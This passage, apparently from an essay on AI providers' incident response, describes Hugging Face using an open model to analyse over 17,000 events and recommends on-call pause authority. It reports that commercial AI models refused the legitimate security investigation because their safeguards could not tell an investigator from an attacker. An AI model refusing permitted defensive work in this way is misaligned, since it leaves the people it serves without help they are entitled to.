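Hugging Face made a similar change after the attack, so that a serious alert now reaches an employee within minutes on any day of the week. It also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use an open model on its own machines. A provider that expects to answer urgent messages should set up and test such a model beforehand.

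The on-call employee also needs written instructions and the authority to pause an account. OpenAI's software raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack, but the staff who investigated it let the test continue. A scheme could make that outcome less likely by listing a few situations that require a pause unless a second employee objects, such as when an account is attacking other computers and its owner denies knowing about it. Each provider should adopt its own version of the list, because a common rule for refusing customers could raise antitrust problems.
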